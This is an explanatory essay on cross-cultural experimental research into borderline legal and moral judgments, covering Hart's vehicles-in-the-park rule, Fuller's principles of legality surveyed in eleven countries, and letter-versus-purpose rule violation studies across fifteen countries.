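# Cultural variation in borderline legal and moral judgments, and whose judgments language models match

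## What is a borderline case, and how are cultures compared on one?

A borderline case is one where competent speakers who know all the facts still disagree, or hesitate, about whether a word applies. Such cases are common for legal and moral words such as "law", "violation", "lie", "intentional" and "wrong". For example, two people can agree about everything a salesman said and knew but disagree about whether he lied. Some of this disagreement comes from temperament or experience, and some varies with culture. To measure the cultural part, psychologists and legal philosophers present the same unclear cases to people in many countries. Researchers have since presented such cases to language models to see whose judgments they match. This matters to any developer that uses these words in one set of instructions and applies it worldwide.

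### Vehicles in the park

The best-known borderline cases come from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958), in which the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars and does not apply to someone out for a walk. Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes, and left the question open. He argued that a general word needs a "core of settled meaning", or people could not communicate with it. Around the core lies a "penumbra of debatable cases", which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Someone has to decide these cases because logic does not settle them, and Hart thought that a sound decision rests on some idea of what the law ought to be.

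According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Hart was answering the American legal realists, who he thought had focused too much on difficult appeals and so missed how easily most rules apply. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied to Hart by questioning the easy cases. He imagined that some patriots want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Everyone would call the truck a vehicle, but Fuller doubted that the rule excluded it. He argued that nobody can tell what a rule covers without asking what the rule is for.

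An ambulance on its way to an injured visitor is also a borderline case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) explains. The wording of the rule excludes the ambulance, but admitting it would serve the rule's purpose, if that is safety. People hesitate over the bicycle because they are unsure whether it is a vehicle, whereas they know an ambulance is one but are unsure whether the rule should keep it out.

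Philosophers use the term "open texture" for the fact that the rules for using an ordinary word do not settle every possible case in advance. Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in 1945, and *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes his examples. If what looks like a cat later grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead, is it still a cat? If a metal passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation, is it gold? Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. The use of a vague word such as "heap" or "pink" fluctuates, but people can make the word more precise by agreement, for instance by calling a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. They cannot eliminate open texture this way, because nobody can list beforehand all the cases a definition will have to cover. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein,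 whose drafts Waismann had seen, and considers Waismann's version weaker.

Roller skates are hardly an unforeseen case, so Hart's penumbra also includes a good deal of ordinary vagueness. This matters little for comparing cultures, which depends on what speakers do when a word's meaning doesn't settle a case. Shapiro and Roberts observe that speakers can decide the case one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms, as English speakers did with "biological mother" and "gestational mother" once medicine had separated the two roles. Two communities may choose differently.

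Hart relied on his own sense of English when he wrote "plainly". Legal philosophers have long worked this way, and *Experimental Jurisprudence* (Tobia 2022) defends surveys as an extension of the practice: if an argument depends on a reaction that everyone supposedly shares, someone should check whether they do. Dictionaries are a poor substitute for asking people. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) randomly divided 206 online participants into three groups and asked each person whether ten things were vehicles. One group saw a dictionary definition, another saw data on how the word is used in news text, and the third relied only on its own understanding. People given the definition sometimes counted roller skates as vehicles, which people without it generally did not. Across this and later experiments, which included judges and law students, verdicts reached with either aid differed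 from ordinary judgment 20–35% of the time on average, and 80–100% of the time on the hardest items.

People disagree about borderline cases even within one population. Martinez, a legal scholar at the University of Chicago, gave the contested words of 180 court disputes to 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers. About three-quarters of participants tended to converge on one reading. People had thought these disputes worth taking to court, so a minority of about a quarter is a fair estimate of the disagreement on a borderline case within one population.

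### What "cultures differ" can mean

Suppose researchers tell people in four invented countries about a park that bans vehicles. Half the people in each country read that someone rode an ordinary bicycle through the park, and the other half read that the bicycle had an electric motor. The table shows the share of each group who say the rider broke the rule.

| Country | Ordinary bicycle | Electric bicycle | Effect of the motor |
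|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| B | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| C | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| D | 40% | 40% | none |

A and B differ in their average answer. People in B are stricter about both bicycles by the same 20 points, so the motor matters equally in the two countries. A and C differ in the weight of a factor, meaning how much a feature of the case changes a population's judgments. The motor matters in both countries, but far more in C. In D, the motor does not matter at all.

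A and D have the same overall average, 40%, so a survey that reported only averages would show no difference between them, even though people in one country care about motors and people in the other do not. Someone who knows A's answers can predict B's by adding 20 points, but adding a fixed number to A's answers does not produce D's.

In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) reviewed comparative experiments from across the behavioural sciences. They found that some effects vary in size or change direction between populations. Some populations lack other effects, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal.

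### How a multi-country vignette experiment works

A vignette is a short story that participants read and judge. The researcher writes two versions that differ in one detail and randomly assigns each participant to one of them. Tobia illustrates the method with a study by Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde. In both versions, a mayor builds a highway to improve traffic, knows that the work will harm the environment, and does not care. The construction will disturb some animals in one version and kill them in the other. Participants who read about the deaths agreed more strongly that the mayor had harmed the environment "intentionally", although his attitude was the same in both stories. Because participants were assigned at random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, which leaves the changed detail as the explanation for the difference.

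To run such a study in another country, the team first has the vignette translated and then back-translated. A second translator, who has not seen the original, translates the new version back into the source language, and the team compares the result with the original and corrects any errors in the translation. Local researchers or survey firms then recruit participants, who are again randomly assigned to versions of the vignette within each country.

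Researchers cannot randomly assign people to countries, though. The experiment shows that the motor causes stricter answers within Country C. The motor's larger effect in C than in A is only an observed difference between two groups of people, who may also differ in age, schooling, or how often they see electric bicycles.

Researchers often report the effect of a factor as an odds ratio. The odds of an answer are the number of people who give it divided by the number who do not, and the odds ratio divides the odds in one version by the odds in the other. For 100 people per version in Country A:

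- Ordinary bicycle: 30 yes, 70 no, so the odds are 30/70 = 0.43.
- Electric bicycle: 50 yes, 50 no, so the odds are 50/50 = 1, and the odds ratio is 1/0.43, or about 2.3.

An odds ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 means it makes a "yes" less likely. The number of people who said yes rose from 30 to 50, which is 1.7 times as many, even though the odds ratio is 2.3. The odds ratio is also about 2.3 in Country B, but about 9.3 in Country C.

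Odds ratios and percentage points can give different impressions when countries start from different levels. If "yes" answers rise from 5% to 11%, the odds ratio is again about 2.3, but the gap is 6 points instead of 20. The motor then appears to matter as much in this country as in A when measured by the odds ratio, but less when measured in percentage points, so it helps to check which measure a study used.

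The last step is to test whether the effect itself differs by country, which statisticians call an interaction. For A and C, the researcher divides one odds ratio by the other, gets about 4, and calculates how often chance would produce a figure that far from 1 if the motor had the same effect in both countries. People often skip this test and conclude that the countries differ because the effect is statistically significant in only one of them, which is poor evidence. For example, the number rises from 30 to 50 in every 100 in A, and might rise from 30 to 42 in another country. With 100 people per version, the rise in A is significant by the usual threshold and the other narrowly misses it. Yet the two effects differ by only 8 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40 times in 100.

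### What can pass for a cultural difference

Translation is the most obvious possible cause of a difference between two groups' answers, and back-translation only partly rules it out. Back-translation catches a dropped clause or a wrong tense, but it is much less good at catching a word whose nearest equivalent covers a different range of things. The German for "vehicle" is *Fahrzeug*, which a back-translator will render as "vehicle". But the ordinary German words for watercraft and aircraft are *Wasserfahrzeug* and *Luftfahrzeug*, so a German reader may be readier than an English one to count Hart's airplane as a vehicle. That would spoil a comparison of what Germans and Britons think parks should allow, though it would be a legitimate result in a study of what the nearest words in two languages cover.

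Populations differ in how they use rating scales, regardless of what they think about the case. Some use the ends of a scale freely, while others keep to the middle. For example, people in one country might rate the ordinary bicycle at 3 and the electric one at 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. People elsewhere who hold the same views but go only half as far from the midpoint would answer 3.5 and 5, so the motor would seem to matter half as much to them. A habit of rating everything a point higher is less of a problem, because it raises the average without changing the gap between the two versions. Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem of the midpoint, but answers can still be affected by a readiness to say yes. Henrich and colleagues acknowledged that average self-ratings are difficult to compare across populations, and pointed out that few of the findings in their review depended on such comparisons.

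Comparisons between cultures also depend on who takes part. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced the label WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) to describe the narrow samples from which psychologists were drawing claims about people in general. They cited an analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, which found that 96% of participants lived in Western industrialized countries, home to 12% of the world's population. In the foremost journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates. On many of the measures they reviewed, WEIRD participants were also at the edge of the human range, which makes them a poor stand-in for everyone else. In *A Cultural Species and its Cognitive Phenotypes*, Henrich, Blasi and colleagues (2022) still put the WEIRD share of experimental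 social science above 90%, and warned philosophers in particular against trusting intuitions formed in English.

Adding countries does not solve this problem if each team recruits its own students, or whoever answers online surveys. Students can differ from other people in their country on the effect being studied. In one experiment that Henrich and colleagues describe, unobtrusive religious cues made Canadian students more generous whether or not they were religious, but had no significant effect on non-religious adults outside the university. A team that compared students in one country with non-student adults in another could mistake this kind of difference for a cultural one.

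Participants may also interpret the same story differently. In *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, Baumard and Sperber (2010) suspected that varied results in economic games reflected varied interpretations of the situation more than deep psychological differences. With vignettes, for instance, a reader who has never seen anyone enforce a park notice may assume that the notice in the story is not enforced, and so answer differently from others who share the same concept of a violation. Asking participants what they took the facts to be helps to detect such differences in interpretation. Henrich and colleagues partly answered general doubts about method by noting that the same methods reveal differences in some domains and similarities in others, so the methods do not simply create differences.

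Finally, comparing countries is not the same as comparing cultures, because people within a country differ and differences between countries may not be cultural. On two spatial tasks, boys and girls from middle- and high-income families in Chicago differed as psychologists expected, but researchers found no such difference among poor children. Indian college students' attitudes to tradition were closer to those of American grandparents than to those of American students. Henrich and colleagues give both examples, and in each a single national figure would hide a difference by income or age. They also took no position on what causes differences between populations, and allowed for physical environment and genes as well as social learning. Differences in how people judge a rule about parks could also come from, for example, the country's traffic law or how often people there have paid fines.

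## Do people in different countries share a concept of law?

The word "law" also has borderline cases. Suppose a government passes a decree, keeps it secret, and fines people for breaking it. Some competent speakers will call the decree a bad law, and others will say it isn't a law at all. Since 2020, a small group of researchers has been asking lawyers and lay people what can count as law, and one of the studies covered eleven countries.

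### King Rex and the eight principles

Lon Fuller, who imagined the truck on a pedestal, also wrote the best-known test cases for the word "law". In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he told the story of Rex, an inept king who tries to make law for his subjects and fails in eight ways, each of which breaks a principle that Fuller thought law had to observe. The names of the principles below come from *Fuller and the Folk* (Donelson and Hannikainen, 2020).

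| What Rex does | Principle he breaks |
|---|---|
| Decides every dispute as it comes, without rules | Generality |
| Keeps his rules secret in a diary | Publicity |
| Punishes people for acts that were legal at the time | Prospectivity |
| Writes rules that his subjects cannot understand | Intelligibility |
| Makes rules that contradict one another | Consistency |
| Demands things that nobody is able to do | Possibility |
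| Changes the rules too often for anyone to follow them | Stability |
| Enforces something other than what he announced | Enforcement |

Fuller held that a total failure on any one of these counts produces something "not properly called a legal system at all". He did not require laws to be just, so a clear, public and stable rule can treat people abominably and still satisfy all eight principles. This put him between natural law theorists, who hold that a rule must meet some moral standard to be law, and legal positivists, who hold that only social facts matter, such as whether a legislature enacted the rule. Fuller considered his principles moral because they guarantee people a minimum of fair treatment, such as notice of what the state will punish. Hart replied that they were only principles of good craftsmanship, which poisoners also have, such as avoiding a poison that the victim will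 vomit up at once.

Whatever the principles' moral status, Fuller's claim is partly about what people properly call law, so researchers can check it against what people say.

### Two questions in eleven countries

Donelson and Hannikainen asked one group of Americans whether actual laws observe the principles. They told another group about the "Faraway nations", newly discovered societies with governments and laws, and asked whether the laws there *could* break the principles. On average, people endorsed the principles more often as requirements (58%) than as descriptions of actual laws (50%). Among 73 members of state bar associations, most of them lawyers, the figures were 67% and 47%. The researchers had expected people to say that laws usually observe the principles but don't have to.

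In *Are There Cross-Cultural Legal Principles?*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2021) then ran a similar experiment with 3,054 people in Brazil, Cambodia, Colombia, Germany, India, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They chose countries that differ in language and in the rule of law, since people who live under erratic courts might have formed a different idea of what law is. Native speakers translated the English materials into eight other languages.

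Each participant saw eight pairs of statements, one pair for each principle, and picked one statement from each. Participants assigned to judge actual laws chose, for example, between "Some laws change very frequently" and "No laws change very frequently". Those assigned to judge possible laws saw the same pairs with a word such as "could" added. Participants endorsed a principle by choosing the statement that laws do not, or could not, break it.

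People endorsed the principles 54% of the time for actual laws and 81% of the time for possible laws, an odds ratio of 3.74. The gap was significant in every country and for all eight principles, though it was small for generality (odds ratio 1.79) and very large for consistency (13.97). Across the 88 combinations of eight principles and eleven countries, people tended to endorse the principle in 48 for actual laws and 84 for possible laws.

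### Why the two answers contradict each other

To be consistent, anyone who thinks there could be no retroactive laws must also think there are none, since the existence of even one would show that they are possible. The share of people who say "there could be none" should therefore never be larger than the share who say "there are none". In the eleven countries, it was 27 points larger. Because people were randomly assigned to answer one question or the other, the two groups should have had much the same beliefs. It therefore looks as if at least about a quarter of people would contradict themselves if they answered both questions.

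The same person may not hold both views, though. When Donelson and Hannikainen had a further group of Americans answer both questions together, the difference reversed, with endorsement at 58% for actual laws and 48% for requirements. Donelson points out in *Experimental Legal Philosophy* that the conflict is between groups, and that the studies did not find individuals who held both views at once. People apparently notice the logical connection when they see both questions, and then stop insisting that laws *must* observe the principles. The eleven-country study had no group that answered both, so it is unclear whether people in Poland or India would do the same.

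Another explanation is that the two groups had different senses of "law" in mind. Some concepts, which philosophers call dual character concepts, seem to have one set of criteria for ordinary membership and another for true membership. For example, a researcher who runs experiments for a living but doesn't care what they show is a scientist in one sense but, many people feel, not truly a scientist. If "law" is such a concept, a secret law is a law in one sense, because a legislature enacted it, but not truly a law. People who say secret laws exist and people who say they could not exist would then both be right.

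Flanagan and de Almeida (2024), in *Lawful, but Not Really*, tested this idea on 299 online participants. Some read about a statute that set a minimum speed of 40 miles per hour on a highway and a maximum of 35. Others read a version with a minimum of 25 and a maximum of 75. Other defective statutes were unintelligible, or officials enforced them differently from how they were written. When asked about defective statutes, participants answered 26% of the time that the statute was a law, 36% that it was not, and 38% that it was a law in a sense but ultimately not a law at all.

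The two-senses answer was the most popular by a small margin. Almost two-thirds of the people who judged defective statutes changed their answer from one statute to another, so a lot of them had no settled view. Even for statutes without defects, only 54% of answers were a plain "law". Flanagan and de Almeida wondered whether some participants had suspected a trick question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes critics' broader doubts. The legal philosopher Kenneth Himma argues that if people use the word "law" coherently, it is hard to see what incoherent answers could reveal about it. Other theorists suspect that "law" stands for two different concepts. Still others doubt that dual character concepts are a useful category, partly because people can be prodded into saying "in a sense, but not really" about almost anything.

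### How universal is the agreement?

Hannikainen and colleagues concluded that people's beliefs about the essential properties of law are highly universal. Their data support this for the direction of the effect but not for its size. The odds ratio was below 1.60 in India and the United Kingdom and above 7.50 in Brazil and Poland. If people in a country endorsed the principles 54% of the time for actual laws, an odds ratio of 1.6 would raise that to about 65% for possible laws, and one of 7.5 would raise it to about 90%. The researchers tested whether the effect differed between countries, and differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

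The variation could also have causes other than culture. The two largest effects came from samples that the researchers recruited by word of mouth, and the two smallest from online panels. Panel members who click through a survey without reading it push both figures towards 50%, which shrinks the gap between them. Hannikainen and colleagues acknowledge that differences in attentiveness, in who took part, or in readiness to agree with a statement could explain the variation.

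The samples also differed in age. The Colombians were students who took part for extra credit, with an average age of 22. Cambodia supplied only 100 people, half the target, and their average age was 24. The Dutch averaged 46. Age especially affected answers to the question about actual laws, where people under 25 endorsed the principles 47% of the time and people over 64 endorsed them 65% of the time. Comparing Colombian and Dutch views of actual laws would therefore partly mean comparing young people with middle-aged people. About a third of all participants were law students or law graduates, a far larger share than in any national population.

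None of this is likely to have caused the basic effect, which appeared in every age group and among people with no legal training (odds ratio 3.96). But it does make these figures an unreliable basis for ranking the eleven countries. All eleven also have legislatures and written statutes, so the study cannot show how people see law in a society that has neither.

A more serious worry is that participants took "could" to mean "should". By "There could not be secret laws", they might have meant that secret laws are wrong, and people can consistently think that governments do things they shouldn't. Translation adds to the problem, because one of the Hindi statements used the verb *cāhiye*, which ordinarily means "should". However, India had one of the smallest effects.

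Hannikainen and colleagues anticipated this and asked participants afterwards how much they had been thinking about what laws are usually like, what something has to be like to count as law, and what laws should be like. Those who had judged possible laws did report thinking more about what laws should be like. The researchers then compared two smaller groups. One was the 237 participants who judged possible laws and said they had not been thinking about what laws should be like. The other was the 352 who judged actual laws and said they had thought only about what laws are usually like. Endorsement was 50% for actual laws and 78% for possible ones, an odds ratio of 3.46, which is close to the result for the full sample.

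This is good evidence that a conscious reading of "could" as "should" does not explain the whole effect. It is weaker evidence about any particular country, because the 237 people were spread over eleven countries, about 22 in each. The evidence also relies on people knowing what had influenced them. Hannikainen and colleagues concede that moral disapproval may have influenced people without their noticing, since earlier experiments found that people who answer quickly tend to judge immoral acts impossible.

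### Can an evil rule be a law?

A much older dispute is about what rules demand, rather than how rulers make and apply them, which is the subject of Fuller's principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* notes that people commonly credit Cicero, Augustine and Aquinas with the slogan that an unjust law is not law. Positivists reject the slogan, and many have assumed that ordinary speakers do too. Joseph Raz, for example, thought it obvious that racist laws are laws, and concluded that natural law theory fails to explain "our ordinary concept of law".

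Flanagan and Hannikainen (2020), in *The Folk Concept of Law*, expected their participants to agree with Raz. They told 390 students at Maynooth University in Ireland about an invented country whose constitution gives an elected assembly all lawmaking power and does not mention individual rights. The assembly enacts a grossly unjust statute, such as a ban on interracial marriage. Only 26% of the students considered the statute fully a law, while 30% considered it a law only in a superficial sense and 35% did not consider it a law in any sense. The rest gave answers that fitted no theory.

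Only extreme injustice had this effect. Three hundred online participants, half from the political left and half from the right, judged statutes that were merely divisive, such as ones on assisted suicide or drug use, and 57% treated them as fully law.

Flanagan and de Almeida later asked a separate group of 390 people about wicked conduct that a legislature had legalized or had never banned, such as a husband's sexual violence against his wife. In about 55% of answers, people said the conduct was lawful, and in 36% they said it was lawful in a sense but not really. For morally neutral conduct, the figures were 84% and 10%. Of the participants, 41% called the wicked conduct lawful in every story they read, as positivists would. So people within one sample disagree about whether wickedness affects whether conduct is lawful. Neither project compared countries, so neither can show whether people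 who have lived under racist laws, for instance, would answer differently.

### Penalties in ancient codes

There is also some evidence of agreement about the content of criminal law, from comparing people's judgments today with ancient laws. In *Hammurabi in the genome*, Sznycer and Patrick describe their 2020 study, in which people with no legal training rated offences from the Laws of Eshnunna (a Mesopotamian code about 3,800 years old), China's Tang Code (about 1,400 years old) or modern Pennsylvania. The participants were from the United States and India, according to the University of Central Florida's *New study offers clues to origin of laws*.

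The ancient offences included biting out a man's eye, seizing a boat by fraud, and failing to restrain an aggressive ox that then killed a slave. Participants did not see the original penalties. According to The Conversation's *Intuitions about justice are a consistent part of human nature across cultures*, some set a fine for each offence as if they were lawmakers, and others set a prison sentence. Offences that participants thought were more serious tended to have heavier ancient penalties.

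Sznycer and Patrick infer that human brains share a sense of justice, with universal principles and "open parameters" that each culture fills in. The correlation is impressive given the distance in time, but it was easier to obtain because the Tang offences ranged so widely, from gambling with goods to beating someone to death. Two societies can agree on the order of offences that far apart and still disagree about many in between.

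One very large disagreement concerned the killing of slaves. Under the Tang Code, a master who killed an innocent slave served a year of penal servitude or paid 20 copper *chin*, whereas someone who beat a person to death in a brawl faced strangulation or a fine of 120. Modern participants considered the killing of the slave very serious. Tang lawmakers and modern participants both condemned killing, but they differed over how much a slave's death counted. A general ranking of offences does not reveal that kind of difference.

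### From principles to particular cases

The same gap appears with Fuller's principles. Donelson and Hannikainen asked 104 Americans to judge the principles in the abstract and also to judge particular rules that broke them. In one story, a legislature passes one bill that forbids driving above 80 kilometres per hour on a highway and another that forbids driving below 85. The police ticket many drivers, and state revenue soars. People endorsed the principles 67% of the time in the abstract. In particular cases, they applied them only 21% of the time and otherwise accepted that the offending rules were "truly" laws. People did not endorse the principles less after judging the cases, or judge the cases more strictly after considering the principles.

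Flanagan and de Almeida also used contradictory speed limits, yet about 74% of their answers denied that a defective statute was fully a law. They tested only three of the eight principles, and they offered the two-senses answer, which Donelson and Hannikainen had not. The two sets of online participants differed by about 50 points, probably in large part because of the choice of cases and the wording of the question. That difference is bigger than most that people would want to attribute to culture, so researchers who compare countries on particular cases will need to keep the cases and the wording the same.

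The eleven-country study asked only about abstract statements. Those statements contain borderline words, such as "frequently", and people can accept a principle without agreeing about what breaks it. Suppose everyone in two countries holds that laws could not change very frequently, but only people in one country regard a customs tariff that changes every month as a law. People in both countries would still give the same answers to Hannikainen and colleagues' questions. People may also agree that something is a law but disagree about whether someone has broken it.

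## Has a rule been broken when its wording and its purpose disagree?

Suppose the owner of a flat forbids shoes indoors to keep the floor clean. A guest in dirty boots breaks the rule, and a guest with clean bare feet does not. But the rule's wording and purpose conflict if a guest wears brand-new shoes that leave no dirt, or walks in with muddy bare feet.

Researchers use this rule and others like it to study how people decide whether someone has broken a rule. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) set out the four cases in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* and also asked language models about stories of this kind.

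### How the four cases work

The letter of a rule is what its words literally cover, and its purpose is the aim behind it. Each guest's case combines the two differently. The names in the last column come from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer.

| Guest | Against the letter? | Against the purpose? | Type of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty boots | Yes | Yes | Core |
| Clean bare feet | No | No | Off-topic |
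| Brand-new shoes | Yes | No | Overinclusive |
| Dirty bare feet | No | Yes | Underinclusive |

For Hart's rule against vehicles in the park, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a car driven at full speed (core), a calm walker (off-topic), Fuller's truck on a pedestal (overinclusive) and a visitor who swings a chainsaw in all directions (underinclusive).

Only the new shoes and the dirty bare feet show whether a participant goes by the letter of the rule or its purpose, because the two give different answers in those cases. They give the same answer for dirty boots and clean bare feet, so those cases mainly show whether participants have understood the rule. Legal scholars call it textualism to decide a conflict between the two by the letter, and purposivism to decide it by the purpose.

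Researchers need both cases because someone who says the new shoes break the rule may simply be strict. Almeida's doctoral thesis, *Breaking Rules* (2020), distinguishes four kinds of people. Textualists say the new shoes break the rule and the dirty feet don't, while purposivists do the reverse. "Rule maximalists" say both break it, and "rule minimalists" say neither does. Researchers therefore look at how much more readily people say "broken" about the new shoes than about the dirty feet.

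### A guide dog and a quiet dog

Most people consider both a rule's wording and its purpose. In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020), 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one ran about and barked at customers. Each volunteer judged four of eight visits to the restaurant.

| What the customer brought | Said the customer broke the rule |
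|---|---|
| Dog in a realistic pig costume | 98% |
| Misbehaved dog | 96% |
| Quiet dog that looks like a toy | 90% |
| Guide dog | 48% |
| Stuffed dog | 44% |
| Robot dog | 27% |
| Cat | 23% |
| Goldfish | 7% |

Volunteers also rated whether each thing was a dog and whether it bothered the other customers. Both ratings predicted their verdicts, and in later experiments that varied these two factors directly, the rule's wording had a stronger effect than its purpose. When Struchiner and colleagues gave people all four types of case, participants said the rule was broken most often in core cases, then in overinclusive ones, then in underinclusive ones, and seldom in off-topic ones.

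Volunteers were equally sure that the quiet dog and the guide dog were dogs, and thought that both bothered customers very little (2.6 and 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7). Yet 90% said the quiet dog's owner had broken the rule, and only 48% said so of the guide dog's owner. Neither the rule's wording nor its stated purpose can explain this 42-point difference. Some volunteers may have known that the law often exempts guide dogs. Others probably felt that someone who needs a guide dog does nothing wrong by bringing it, and so said the owner hadn't broken the rule.

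### Fifteen countries

Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, ran a survey experiment in 15 countries to find out whether people elsewhere judge rules in the same way. Their studies, which also included a comparison of lay people with legal experts and a laboratory game, involved 5,794 people in total. Survey participants tended to judge by a rule's wording rather than its purpose, though the strength of this tendency varied markedly between countries. Legal experts relied on the wording more than lay people did.

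Almeida's thesis describes an earlier round of this work, in which several members of the same team surveyed 2,964 people in eleven countries. In each country, they tested whether people were more likely to say the rule was broken in overinclusive cases, such as the new shoes, or in underinclusive ones, such as the dirty feet.

| Which way people leaned | Countries, with number of participants |
|---|---|
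| Towards the letter | Finland (142), Germany (359), Italy (350), Lithuania (191), Poland (271) |
| No detectable lean | Brazil (207), Colombia (259), India (254), United States (254) |
| Towards the purpose | Netherlands (391), Spain (286) |

The Netherlands and Spain were at one extreme. Almeida names Lithuania, Finland, Poland and Italy as countries where a rule's wording clearly prevailed over its purpose. The result surprised the researchers, who had expected people everywhere to lean towards the wording.

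The middle group is less certain than the other two. It contains the countries whose gaps were not statistically significant, and Brazil only narrowly missed the 5% cut-off. If Brazilians had no lean, chance would produce a gap at least as large as theirs 5.1% of the time. Brazil may therefore differ very little from some of the countries in the top row. The contrast between the top and bottom rows is much better supported, because people in those two sets of countries leaned significantly in opposite directions.

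Recruitment also differed. The Brazilian and Polish teams posted the survey on social media and asked colleagues, friends and students to pass it on, which probably produced an unusually well-educated sample. In Spain, a survey firm supplied a sample that matched the general population. Differences between the Polish and Spanish results may therefore partly reflect education.

Almeida responds by comparing countries where the teams recruited in similar ways. The samples from Poland, Brazil and Colombia were probably skewed in the same direction, yet Poles leaned towards the rule's wording while Brazilians and Colombians showed no clear lean. Paid survey services supplied participants in Germany, Spain and the United States, yet people in those countries fell into three different groups. Recruitment therefore cannot fully explain the differences between countries, though it could still have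 shifted individual countries' results in either direction.

Participants in this round favoured a rule's wording less than those in the published survey, who favoured it over the purpose overall. A country's place in the table could therefore change with different participants or stories. Apart from India, Almeida's list contains only countries that he counts as Western, all with highly developed legal systems. He guesses that lay people under very different institutions would lean towards the purpose, but he had no data on them.

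### Why the lead varies

Hannikainen and colleagues trace the variation to moral appraisal, a participant's view of how good or bad the act was. This view affected judgments of whether the act broke the rule more in some countries than in others.

A made-up example shows how this can reverse a country's lean. Each figure is the share of people who say the guest broke the rule.

| Guest | Country E | Country F |
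|---|---|---|
| Clean bare feet | 5% | 5% |
| Brand-new shoes | 45% | 45% |
| Dirty bare feet | 25% | 55% |
| Dirty boots | 65% | 95% |

Wearing shoes adds 40 points in both countries. Dirtying the floor, which most people would think inconsiderate, adds 20 points in E and 50 in F. People in E therefore condemn the new shoes 20 points more than the dirty feet, while people in F condemn the dirty feet 10 points more than the new shoes. E looks textualist and F looks purposivist, although the rule's wording matters equally in both. A survey with only the new-shoes question would show no difference between the countries.

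This is the same kind of difference as the one between countries A and C in the electric bicycle example, where people give the same factor different weight. People in both E and F count the dirt against the guest, but to different degrees.

Two populations could also give different verdicts because they appraise the conduct differently, for example if one minds dirty floors more. Hannikainen and colleagues' explanation concerns how people get from that appraisal to a verdict on the rule. Two people may be equally annoyed by the muddy footprints, yet one concludes that the guest broke the rule while the other says the guest was rude but broke no rule.

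Researchers cannot randomly assign moral opinions to people. Someone who has already decided that the guest broke the rule may think worse of the guest for that reason, which would make moral appraisal seem more influential than it is. In later experiments summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia, however, a rule's purpose affected verdicts much more when the purpose was morally good than when it was bad, so morality does seem to influence the verdict.

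Almeida points out an ambiguity in the stories. The owner of the flat wants a clean floor, which is also a reasonable thing to want, so a participant who excuses the new shoes may be following the owner's intention or their own sense of what is fair. To separate the two, Almeida and others wrote a story about a Brazilian city whose council unanimously bans houses on its hillsides. Of the 50 councillors, 30 want to raise land prices by clearing the slums, and 20 want to protect the people who live there from landslides. A house on a hillside with no risk of landslides conflicts with the majority's aim but not with the better aim of protecting residents. The shoes rule involves no such conflict, so it cannot show whether people who favour a rule's purpose, in Spain for example, care about what the rule-maker wanted or about what is right.

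### The matching game

Why would people go by the letter at all, if it means condemning a guest who did no harm? Hannikainen and colleagues tested one possible reason with a game for two players. It works like this:

1. Both players consider the same rule and the same act.
2. Each decides whether the act broke the rule, without communicating with the other.
3. The players earn a reward if their answers match. It does not matter which answer they match on.

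Suppose 60% of people privately think the guest in new shoes broke the rule. If everyone gives their own opinion, two players picked at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A player who knows about the 60/40 split should answer "broken" whatever their own opinion, because that answer has a 60% chance of a match and "not broken" only 40%. If all players reason this way, they all answer "broken" and always match.

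They would also always match if they all answered "not broken", so the reward favours neither answer. Each player has to guess what the other will say. In economics, a focal point is an answer that both players are likely to think of. Two friends who lose each other at a railway station, for example, might both wait under the big clock. Hannikainen and colleagues suggest that the literal meaning of a rule is a focal point. Both players can see that the rule mentions shoes and that the guest is wearing some, but neither can see how much the other cares about floors. Players did keep more closely to the letter of the rule when they had a reason to match.

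### Does the game explain textualism?

Struchiner and colleagues had already argued more broadly, in their paper on the restaurant, that people who disagree about morality need some other way to agree on what a rule requires. Legislators with different values may never agree on what a law should achieve, but they do eventually vote on a text. If everyone follows that text, people can predict what others will expect of them and plan accordingly. The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin argue that even people who were "angels but not gods" would need definite rules, because they would want to do right without always knowing what was right.

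Bystranowski, Hannikainen and Tobia (2025), in *Legal Interpretation as Coordination*, argue that judges try to read a rule as other judges, officials and the public would, and that the plain meaning is often the easiest reading for them all to converge on. Reading rules this way makes the law more uniform and predictable.

The game shows that wanting to match other people can make someone interpret a rule more literally. It is weaker evidence that people naturally converge on the letter of a rule, because players may have chosen whatever answer they thought most people would give. If so, a reward for matching will push the minority towards the letter where most people already go by it, but could push the minority away from it where most people go by the purpose. Running the game with people who lean towards the purpose, like the Dutch and Spanish participants in Almeida's table, would separate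 these explanations. If they also moved towards the letter, the idea that people naturally converge on it would be much more convincing.

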